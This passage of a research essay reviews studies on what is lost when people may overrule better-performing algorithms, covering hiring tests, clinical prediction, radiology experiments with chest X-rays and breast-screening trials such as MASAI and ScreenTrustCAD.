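Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, came closer to such a test by studying what happened when managers could overrule a score. They had data from 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. They encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whom they liked.

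The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive because workers received weeks of paid training and half left within about 99 days. Adding the test to human judgment lengthened stays by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They compared 445 managers, adjusting for location and the mix of applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between managers, hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

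Some of the passed-over applicants were hired by the same firms in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red hires. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Managers might have been accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers, so Hoffman and colleagues also checked output per hour where they had the data, and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

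The study is observational, since nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. They also found no link between delays in hiring and worker quality, which makes it less likely that the passed-over applicants did well merely because they were the ones willing to wait.

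The managers in this study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. For the jobs they studied, though, the evidence suggests that managers too often treated candidates as exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations.

### Objections to the comparisons

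Many of the studies and the formulas they tested are decades old. For premise 1, this mostly helps the case for algorithms, because a sum of 21 facts is a weak method by current standards. But a formula can also go out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking any formula after several years, and reply that a professional's experience also comes from the past. An institution can recheck a formula by counting its hits and misses, but few institutions keep such a count for their staff.

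The outcomes in these studies are often poor measures of what people care about. Random error in the outcome favors neither the formula nor the human judge, but it makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Kuncel and colleagues give an example in which true correlations of 0.32 and 0.39 appear as 0.25 and 0.30. A systematic mismatch between the measured outcome and the actual goal is more serious. If a college wants interesting graduates and a study scores everyone on first-year grades, a formula fitted to grades has an unfair advantage over an admissions officer who was looking for something else.

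Another reason for caution is that neither method was clearly ahead in nearly half of the 136 studies. Meehl counted these ties in favor of the formula because it is usually cheaper, and once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But a lower cost does not show that anyone got a worse decision from a clinician, and the formula is not always cheaper. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, which a clinician paid $30 an hour could do in 10 to 40 minutes. The count of ties is also uncertain. A formula that was right 8 percentage points more often could count as a tie, which hides some real differences. On the other hand, Grove and Meehl left out studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, so they probably missed some real ties.

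Nearly all of these studies compare the human alone with the algorithm alone, which is their most important limitation. Professionals often answer that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl reply that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant, so when the formula and the committee disagree, the school has to follow one of them. That is correct, but a committee that has seen the formula's prediction may disagree with it less often, and for better reasons, than one that has not. The 136 studies therefore support premise 1 for many kinds of prediction but provide little evidence about premise 2, the claim that giving a human the final say loses part of the advantage. Later experiments test humans assisted by algorithms, who on average have done worse than the better of the human alone and the algorithm alone.

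### The duty to use the better method

Grove and Meehl thought the evidence also settled an ethical question. They wrote that using the less accurate of two methods for decisions about parole, treatment or careers is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical." Dawes, who had reviewed the evidence with Meehl and the psychologist David Faust in *Science* in 1989, agreed that professionals who refuse the better method harm their clients.

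Grove and Meehl reject the common objection that a formula treats a person as an object. They argue that a doctor who chooses penicillin because it worked best in studies can still be kind to the patient. In their view, a professional who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the client for the professional's own comfort rather than treating the client as an end.

This argument is strongest when an accurate prediction helps the client get what they want, as when a patient wants the treatment most likely to work. It is weaker in a case like the Illinois parole study. More accurate forecasts there would have protected the public, but the prisoners whose failure the psychiatrists did not foresee had reason to prefer the psychiatrists' forecasts.

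## What is lost when a person may overrule a better algorithm

Institutions that adopt an algorithm usually leave a person in charge of the decision, and researchers have measured in many experiments how much this reduces accuracy.

### The override formula for any number of options

The earlier formula for override loss covers yes-or-no decisions. A more general version also covers choices among several options, such as diagnoses. Divide the cases into those where the person keeps the algorithm's answer and those where the person overrides it. In the first group the final answer is the algorithm's answer, so accuracy is the same. The whole difference comes from the second group:

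final accuracy − algorithm's accuracy = *o* × (*q* − *r*)

Here *o* is the share of all cases the person overrides, *q* is how often the person is right in those cases, and *r* is how often the algorithm would have been right in them.

In a yes-or-no decision, either the person or the algorithm must be right whenever they disagree, so *r* = 1 − *q*. This gives the earlier formula and its requirement that more than half of the overrides be right. With more than two options, both can be wrong, so overrides can help even when fewer than half are right. Suppose a doctor overrides diagnostic software in 20 of 100 cases. The doctor is right in 7 of the 20, the software would have been right in 5, and both are wrong in 8. Only 35% of the overrides are right, but they still add two correct diagnoses overall.

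Nobody can correct more errors than the algorithm makes, which limits how often overriding can help. If software for a yes-or-no decision errs in 10 cases out of 100, anyone who overrides it more than 20 times lowers accuracy, because at most 10 of the overrides can be right. If it errs in 2 cases out of 100, the limit falls to 4. A person who improves on today's software can therefore reduce the accuracy of better software by overriding it at the same rate.

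### What the pooled experiments found

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured the performance of humans alone, algorithms alone, and humans assisted by algorithms. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output, so the review comes close to testing the effect of giving humans the final say.

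The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the review converted the results to a common unit called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People assisted by an algorithm did better than unaided people by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human alone and the algorithm alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That average loss combines a loss of 0.54 where the algorithm was better than the person and a gain of 0.46 where the person was better. Premise 2, that a human final say loses part of the algorithm's advantage, concerns only cases where the algorithm was better, so the relevant loss is 0.54, more than twice the average.

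One set of experiments in the review shows both results. The researchers used the same interface and participant pool, and equally accurate software, for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and people assisted by the software 69%. Assisted people thus lost 4 points of the software's 18-point advantage over people alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and assisted people 90%. The assisted people must have corrected at least 17 of the software's 27 errors per hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the software.

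The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options with an algorithm's help, they did worse than the better of the human or the algorithm alone, by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, though this could be chance. Most decisions that laws reserve for people are choices from a fixed set of options.

The review covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, many of which tested crowdworkers or students on tasks built for the laboratory. The results also varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor predictor of results in any particular hospital or court. A person who lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent a few very harmful errors.

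Newer evidence doesn't support an earlier hint that the loss was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with almost entirely different experiments. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, assisted people beat unaided people by 0.53. Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI alone. In those, assisted people did worse than the better of unaided people and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong, but the pattern matches that of the earlier review.

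Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the software. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the software, assisted people did worse by 0.17 without this feedback and better by 0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the software explained its answers, assisted people did clearly worse without feedback, by 0.31, and better with it by 0.30, though that gain is uncertain.

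None of the 10 papers randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. The objection also applies to some professions more than others. Parole boards seldom learn whether they were right, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic for people in their position. Institutions that can provide feedback, for example by showing radiologists their patients' biopsy results, have some reason to expect a smaller loss.

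### Why people reject good advice

One reason people overrule a better algorithm is that they lose faith in it after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They forgave a human forecaster's errors more readily. Even an accurate algorithm makes some mistakes, so someone who works with it every day will see many of them.

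People may also dislike what they would have to do to follow the advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and surgery were true. Beside each account was a score from a fictitious lie detector, which for half of the participants was right 89% of the time. Performance was the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. The detector alone scored 0.90 and the people using it scored 0.76. The experiment had no unaided group, but in earlier research unaided people scored near 0.5. If that holds here, the participants kept about two-thirds of the detector's advantage over unaided people.

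On a 100-point scale, these participants moved the detector's accusations about 17 points toward "truthful" on average, but moved its favorable verdicts by less than 3 points. They changed accusations most when the detector was most confident. Part of that is an artifact of the scale, since a score near the end has more room to move toward the middle, but this can't explain why people changed accusations so much more than favorable verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and want to avoid the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

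Leniency alone would not have lowered the participants' scores, even if they thought a false accusation was worse than a missed lie, because the measure depends only on the order in which people rank the accounts. Someone who moved every account the same distance toward "truthful" would get the same score. The participants must therefore have rated some lies as more truthful than some true accounts, where the detector had ranked them correctly. Suspicion of real lie detectors is more reasonable, because they often fail on new kinds of statements. Even so, Loconte and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which a real model was right 69% of the time, and people who could overrule it brought accuracy back to chance.

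Workers may also reject advice because of how taking it might look to others. Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 freelancers to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. When workers knew the evaluator would see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog assigned this condition at random, so the visibility caused the drop.

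The workers' fear was justified. Almog later had some of them rate other workers and paid them to pick accurate colleagues. They still penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A hospital or agency that publicly expresses concern about rubber-stamping could put its staff under the same pressure.

### Combining two opinions badly

Someone who trusts the algorithm can still lose accuracy by giving its advice the wrong weight. Many people roughly average their own estimate with the advice. If the two have independent errors, of typical size *h* for the person and *a* for the algorithm, the typical error of the average is

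√(*h*² + *a*²) / 2

If a person's errors are uncorrelated with an algorithm's, averaging their estimates is more accurate than using the algorithm alone only when the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the algorithm's. Suppose that software for valuing houses is typically off by $10,000. Averaging its figure with that of an agent who is typically off by $15,000 reduces the error to about $9,000. With an agent who is typically off by $25,000, the error rises to about $13,500. Giving the second agent's estimate a weight of 14% instead of 50% would bring the error down to about $9,300, which is still better than the software alone.

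The best weight also changes from case to case. Applying much the same weight every time is called *naive advice weighting*. Suppose a nurse always moves the software's prediction of a patient's hospital stay a third of the way toward the nurse's own estimate. The software predicts four days for one patient, but only the nurse knows that the patient has nowhere to go and will stay for ten. The nurse adjusts too little, and the combined estimate of six days is much too low. With other patients the nurse has only a hunch, so the same adjustment is too large and mostly adds noise.

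Double counting is a subtler mistake. A doctor and a program may agree because both have seen the same laboratory result, in which case their agreement proves less than it seems to. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show that the benefit of giving someone an algorithm's advice equals the value of the new information in the advice minus a penalty for using it badly, as people do when they double count. If the penalty exceeds that value, the advice makes the person's decisions worse.

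In their model, the doctor and the program each hold some clues from a common pool and report the average of what their clues indicate. The *overlap* is the share of the program's clues that the doctor already has. Suppose that general background knowledge is worth 10 clues, the doctor has 10 more, and the program has 20, of which 8 are also the doctor's. The overlap is 40%. The doctor weighs each opinion correctly by the number of clues behind it but treats the two as independent. On a scale where background knowledge alone gives an average squared error of 1, the model's formulas give these results:

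| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.500 |
| Assisted doctor who double counts | 0.350 |
| Program alone | 0.333 |
| Assisted doctor who allows for the overlap | 0.327 |

The doctor has two clues that the program lacks, and an ideal doctor would use them to do slightly better than the program. The actual doctor in effect counts the shared clues twice and does worse than the program, though far better than an unaided doctor. With the same overlap, the assisted doctor would have beaten a program with 17 clues or fewer. Double counting can therefore produce augmentation without synergy even when the doctor doesn't distrust the software.

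Amin and colleagues also derive that if the overlap is above one half, a weak program makes the doctor's decisions worse than having no program. If programs keep improving while people go on double counting, the program alone eventually does best at any overlap. That fits the split in the 2024 review between tasks where the algorithm was better and tasks where the person was. The model doesn't show how common double counting is, but Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treat the software's reading and their own as more independent than they are.

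### Inattention when the software is good

People may stop paying attention if the software rarely needs correcting. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who chose which applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical skill. The applications came from real people whose scores on an international mathematics test were known, so each choice had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters near-perfect software, good software, weak software or none, and told them how accurate it was. They practiced with feedback before judging the 32 applications that counted.

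Recruiters with the weak software spent about 30 seconds on each application. Those with the good software spent about 19 seconds, roughly the same as recruiters with no software. Dell'Acqua concludes that better software can lead to worse decisions. The evidence for this is thin if one counts only right and wrong choices, because recruiters with the weak software were right only one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance. The gap was clearer on a 10-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence.

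The override formula brings out something else in these results. The last column below follows from the other figures, all of which are approximate.

| Software | Accuracy of software alone | Share overridden | Accuracy of assisted recruiters | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect | 100% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Good | 85% | 26% | 74% | 30% |
| Weak | 75% | 47% | 75% | 50% |

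Recruiters without software were right 72% of the time. Those who used the good software were right about 74% of the time, but would have reached 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations. They fell short because they overrode it in about a quarter of cases and were wrong in most of those. Inattention may have made their overrides less accurate.

A firm that must keep a recruiter in charge might gain a little from weaker software, if the small difference is real. A firm that can choose freely should let the good software decide, since it beats every group of recruiters except those with near-perfect software, whom it roughly matches. Dell'Acqua leaves this option out of the theoretical model by assuming that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, and so is never worse than the software. The recruiters in the experiment were far less accurate than that, and the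 more experienced ones even gained less from the near-perfect software than the others did.

### Overriding too much and deferring too much

Mistaken overrides cause override loss, but deferring to a wrong answer does not, although researchers often treat both as misplaced trust. Someone who defers to a wrong answer ends up with the same error that the algorithm would have made alone. Deference can still waste a person's knowledge, and can even leave the person worse off than without the software.

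Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured how often teams wrongly rejected or accepted AI suggestions in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. Teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, then gave a final answer. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. When one system gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team rejected the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

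The teams still did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. In 5.5% of cases they even found the right answer after everyone had started with a wrong one, which is impossible in a yes-or-no decision. But the organizers had chosen questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, and the AI systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Overrides therefore had an unusually good chance of improving the result, because the AI systems made many errors and the people were experts who could correct them.

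People have less room to improve on the algorithm when matching faces. In the earlier experiments that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI assistance never exceeded the AI's own accuracy. The EU AI Act's two-person check will apply to decisions of this kind, and the act warns about trusting a system too much but not about trusting it too little. That warning could prevent harm when the software is weak, but it could encourage more of the overrides that lower accuracy when the software is better than the people overseeing it.

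## Radiologists and image-reading AI

Researchers can show a radiologist the same scan with and without an AI's reading of it. Radiology is therefore a good place to test premise 2, that giving a person the final say loses part of the algorithm's advantage.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and had them read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes), or both. The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, used only the image. Both the AI and the radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding, and the radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

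Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required a very large number of them, so Agarwal and colleagues mostly compared each radiologist's work across conditions. In the largest part of the experiment, 159 radiologists read different patients' cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it.

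The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' own in the best possible way would have scored 0.88. The radiologists' readings therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, and radiologists who used the final say ideally would have improved on the AI.

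Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the actual radiologists more accurate on average. They did pay attention to the predictions, which shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but the typical radiologist who saw them still did worse than the AI alone. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which suggests that private information has modest value here.

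The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and hurt when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who had confidently ruled out a finding. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither their experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would, although a later analysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among those who judged their own accuracy well.

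The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Few of the radiologists dismissed the AI, since only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

### How the radiologists combined two readings

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, so a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3. An ideal reader would start from the odds suggested by their own reading and multiply them by the strength of the AI's evidence. That strength is a ratio: how much more common such a prediction is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. The model lets people give each part too much or too little weight:

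log(reported odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' *d* was 0.88 and their *b* only 0.26, which means they gave their own reading nearly its proper weight but the AI's only about a quarter. AI evidence that should have tripled the odds of disease raised them by only a third.

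Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but that mistake alone cannot make a radiologist worse off, because moving even a quarter of the way toward the right answer still brings them closer to it. The harm comes from double counting. The radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's as independent, even though both came from the same image. In the model that fits best, they interpret the AI's prediction as someone who had seen nothing would, instead of considering what it adds to what they have already seen.

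A hypothetical example shows how this can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 30%, and the AI then puts it at 25%. For someone who had not seen the image, the AI's estimate would be evidence of disease, since it triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. But the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow. Suppose that, among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to the radiologist, an AI estimate of 25% is one and a half times as common in those without the disease as in those with it. For this radiologist, the estimate is then evidence against disease.

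| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the AI's prediction | 0.43 | 30% |
| Ideal reader (0.43 ÷ 1.5) | 0.29 | 22% |
| Reader who treats the readings as independent (0.43 × 3) | 1.29 | 56% |
| The same reader with the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88 | 0.63 | 39% |

The AI's prediction should have lowered the radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease, but the radiologist raises it above both the initial estimate and the AI's. Judging by their recommendations, participants considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed disease, so they would recommend follow-up when the probability exceeded about 33%. In this example, seeing the AI's prediction leads the radiologist to recommend a follow-up that neither the unaided radiologist nor the ideal reader would have recommended.

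The radiologist limits the damage here by giving the AI little weight, since full weight would have taken the radiologist to 56%. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire in such cases unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the model by sorting readings according to what it predicts. They compared how an ideal reader would update with how someone who ignores the overlap would. They then measured how seeing the AI's prediction changed the radiologists' actual error, which averages 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

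| Compared with someone who ignores the overlap, an ideal reader would move | Share of readings | Change in error from seeing the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| In the opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |
| In the same direction, at least as far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| In the same direction, but less far | 52.4% | +0.032 |

These changes add up to almost exactly zero when weighted by their shares of the readings, because large gains in a quarter of the readings offset smaller losses in the rest.

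The experiment directly showed no average benefit. The shares in the table are less certain because nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image. Agarwal and colleagues had to infer it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without the AI, then estimate what an ideal reader would have concluded.

The radiologists revised their estimates downward when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists fear liability and so revise upward but never downward.

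Agarwal and colleagues calculated, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time, that if radiologists cannot unlearn these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They simulated this arrangement from the experimental data, and no hospital has tried it. Radiologists who knew they received only the cases the AI was unsure about might read them differently.

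### The limits of an expert panel

These results depend on what counts as the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to assess every patient with access to the clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. They had little choice, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged. Doctors also order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose scans worried them, so medical records provide little information about the others. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which researchers see outcomes only for cases that people decided one way.

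The share of radiologists the AI beats depends on the standard used to score them. Agarwal and colleagues also scored everyone against the average opinion of the other participants, and by that measure the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. When they kept the panel as the standard but dropped the cases on which the panel was close to evenly balanced, the AI beat 61%.

Either standard could be unfair. Scoring against other participants may reward radiologists for sharing their colleagues' habits, while scoring against the panel puts the AI at a disadvantage because the panel saw clinical histories that the AI did not. The AI's rank also varied by condition. It beat 89% of the radiologists at spotting partly collapsed lung tissue but only 43% at spotting air that had leaked around a lung. A legal duty to sign the report applies to all these findings, regardless of how well the AI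 detects each one.

The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for premise 1 than the 78% figure suggests. Its evidence about how people use the AI is stronger, because the overall pattern of gains and losses held under every standard that Agarwal and colleagues tried. But if the AI is only about as good as the average radiologist, less is lost when radiologists don't follow it.

### Arbitration in British breast screening

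Breast screening allows a firmer standard because many missed cancers come to light later. Two linked studies of Google's mammography software used records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Both followed the women for 39 months, so they could count *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, and cancers that doctors found only at the next screening.

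Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared the software alone with the original human decisions on 115,973 women. The software flagged 54.1% of those who had cancer or developed it within the 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It also flagged slightly more healthy women (5.7% compared with 4.8%). These results support premise 1, using cancers rather than opinions as the standard, but the software's alarm threshold needed resetting when Kelly and colleagues ran it on new patients.

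Two people read every NHS mammogram. Some centers send a case to arbitration if the two disagree, and others do so whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how arbitration changes when software replaces the second reader. They used mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centers and kept the first reader's original decisions. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. In some cases they saw two human opinions, and in others one human opinion and the software's marks on the image.

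The arbitrators overruled most of the software's false alarms, 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had flagged who did not have cancer. They also overruled it on 93 women with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of those cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

The two studies together allow a comparison between the software alone and the arrangements with people. Kelly and colleagues report that the software alone flagged 61% of the cancers at these two centers. Applying that rate to the women whom Warren and colleagues analyzed gives approximately these numbers:

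| Who decides | Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | Women without cancer recalled (of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 440 | 3,120 |
| One reader and software, then arbitration | 356 | 1,440 |
| Two readers, then arbitration | 347 | 1,570 |

Replacing the second reader with software made little difference after arbitration, but it cut reading time by an estimated 36% at one center and 44% at the other, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

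The first two rows come close to measuring the loss from giving people the final say. The arrangement with people recalled about 85 fewer women with cancer than the software alone and about 1,700 fewer without it, so it spared about 20 healthy women a recall for each additional cancer it missed. If every error counts the same, people improved greatly on the software and the override loss is negative. It becomes positive if missing a cancer is more than 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

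This comparison probably overstates what patients lost. The arbitrators wrongly overruled the software on 93 women, and experts could locate the cancer for 84 of them. For 36 of those 84, the software had marked only the wrong place, so a recall might not have led doctors to the cancer. Even where it had marked the right place, further tests at the time might not have confirmed a cancer that was found up to three years later.

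The comparison also depends on the software's threshold, which the researchers set to allow many false alarms because human arbitrators would later remove them. Software that decided alone would need a stricter threshold, and would then recall fewer women both with and without cancer. A fair test would set both arrangements to the same false-alarm rate and count the cancers each detected. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the software would remain competitive with human readers at a stricter threshold, but they did not run this test against human arbitration at the two centers.

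Arbitrators dismissed most early signs of cancer, whether the second reader was a human or software. With two human readers, at least one had flagged 51 of the cancers that surfaced after the screening, and the arbitrators recalled 21 of those women. With software as the second reader, the number flagged rose to 124, but the arbitrators recalled only 31 of the women. The software added 73 early warnings but only 10 recalls.

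Earlier mammograms may explain some of this. Arbitrators could compare a new image with the previous one, but the software could not. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the software's opinion. A suspicious area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so arbitrators had a sensible reason to dismiss it, though they were sometimes wrong. Women at their first screening have no earlier image. Among these women, Kelly and colleagues found that the software alone flagged 7.1% and the first human readers flagged 11.8%, and that the software found at least as many cancers. First screenings may therefore be a good place to test whether software can decide alone.

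Ordinary inconsistency probably explains why the arbitrators dismissed the 13 cancers that the original screening had found. They also dismissed about 7% of such cancers when both opinions came from people.

In a simulation, Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with software would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%, but they didn't model how arbitrators would respond to the software. When Warren and colleagues had real arbitrators decide, detection went from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The results probably differ mainly because arbitrators dismissed most of the software's extra warnings, though the simulation also covered five screening services and the arbitration study only two of them.

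### Trials in working clinics

The arbitrators knew their decisions would not affect any patient, and people can behave differently in a study. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) compared how radiologists read the same 758 mammograms in practice and in an experiment. Half the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The radiologists who originally screened these women flagged 34% of them, while those in the experiment flagged 59%.

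AI assistance looks less useful when compared with the original radiologists' accuracy. In the experiment, radiologists assessed 75% of the women correctly without AI and 81% with it, but the original radiologists had assessed 80% correctly without AI. The AI alone was correct for 82%, slightly more than the radiologists it assisted. The X-ray experiment seems to have avoided this problem, since its participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who first read the scans.

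Trials in working clinics avoid it too. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and sorted them by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main test was whether AI made the rate more than 20% worse, and the results showed that it did not. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and had the same rate of false alarms. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI cut radiologists'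 reading work by 44%.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it cannot show how much harm, if any, their final say does, because radiologists decided in both groups. A trial like it would show a benefit from AI in both of the hypothetical hospitals described earlier, although the human final say does harm only in Hospital 1. To tell the hospitals apart, the trial would need a third group of women for whom the AI decided alone. MASAI does measure the effect of a different rule, keeping AI out of screening altogether. Under that rule, screening would have found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.4.

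Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to the missing comparison. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms, and the researchers worked out what different combinations of readers would have found. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists (margin of error 93% to 104%), while one radiologist plus the AI found 104% as many. Karolinska Institutet (2023), which ran the trial, reports that false positives fell by 55% with the AI alone but by only 6% with one radiologist plus the AI. Adding a radiologist to the AI found about 6% more cancers but roughly doubled the number of healthy women recalled. In the British study, people reduced false alarms but missed more cancers. The effect of human involvement depends on whether the person adds to the AI's warnings or filters them.

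ScreenTrustCAD is also limited, because it counted only cancers that the screening went on to diagnose. If the AI flagged a cancer and doctors then dismissed the warning, the study did not count it as one the AI had detected.

Selective labels are also a problem in GEMINI, a British study that used AI as an extra check in live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI flagged 1,345 additional cases for human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers that the screening would otherwise have missed. They dismissed the other 1,290 warnings, often after looking at earlier mammograms. Most of those women were probably healthy, but only follow-up can show how many were not. In the arbitration study, follow-up revealed 80 cancers among the women whose warnings the arbitrators had dismissed.

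## Physicians and language models

Image-reading software does narrow tasks, such as checking a mammogram for signs of cancer. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments from a written account of a patient, so it overlaps with much more of a doctor's work.

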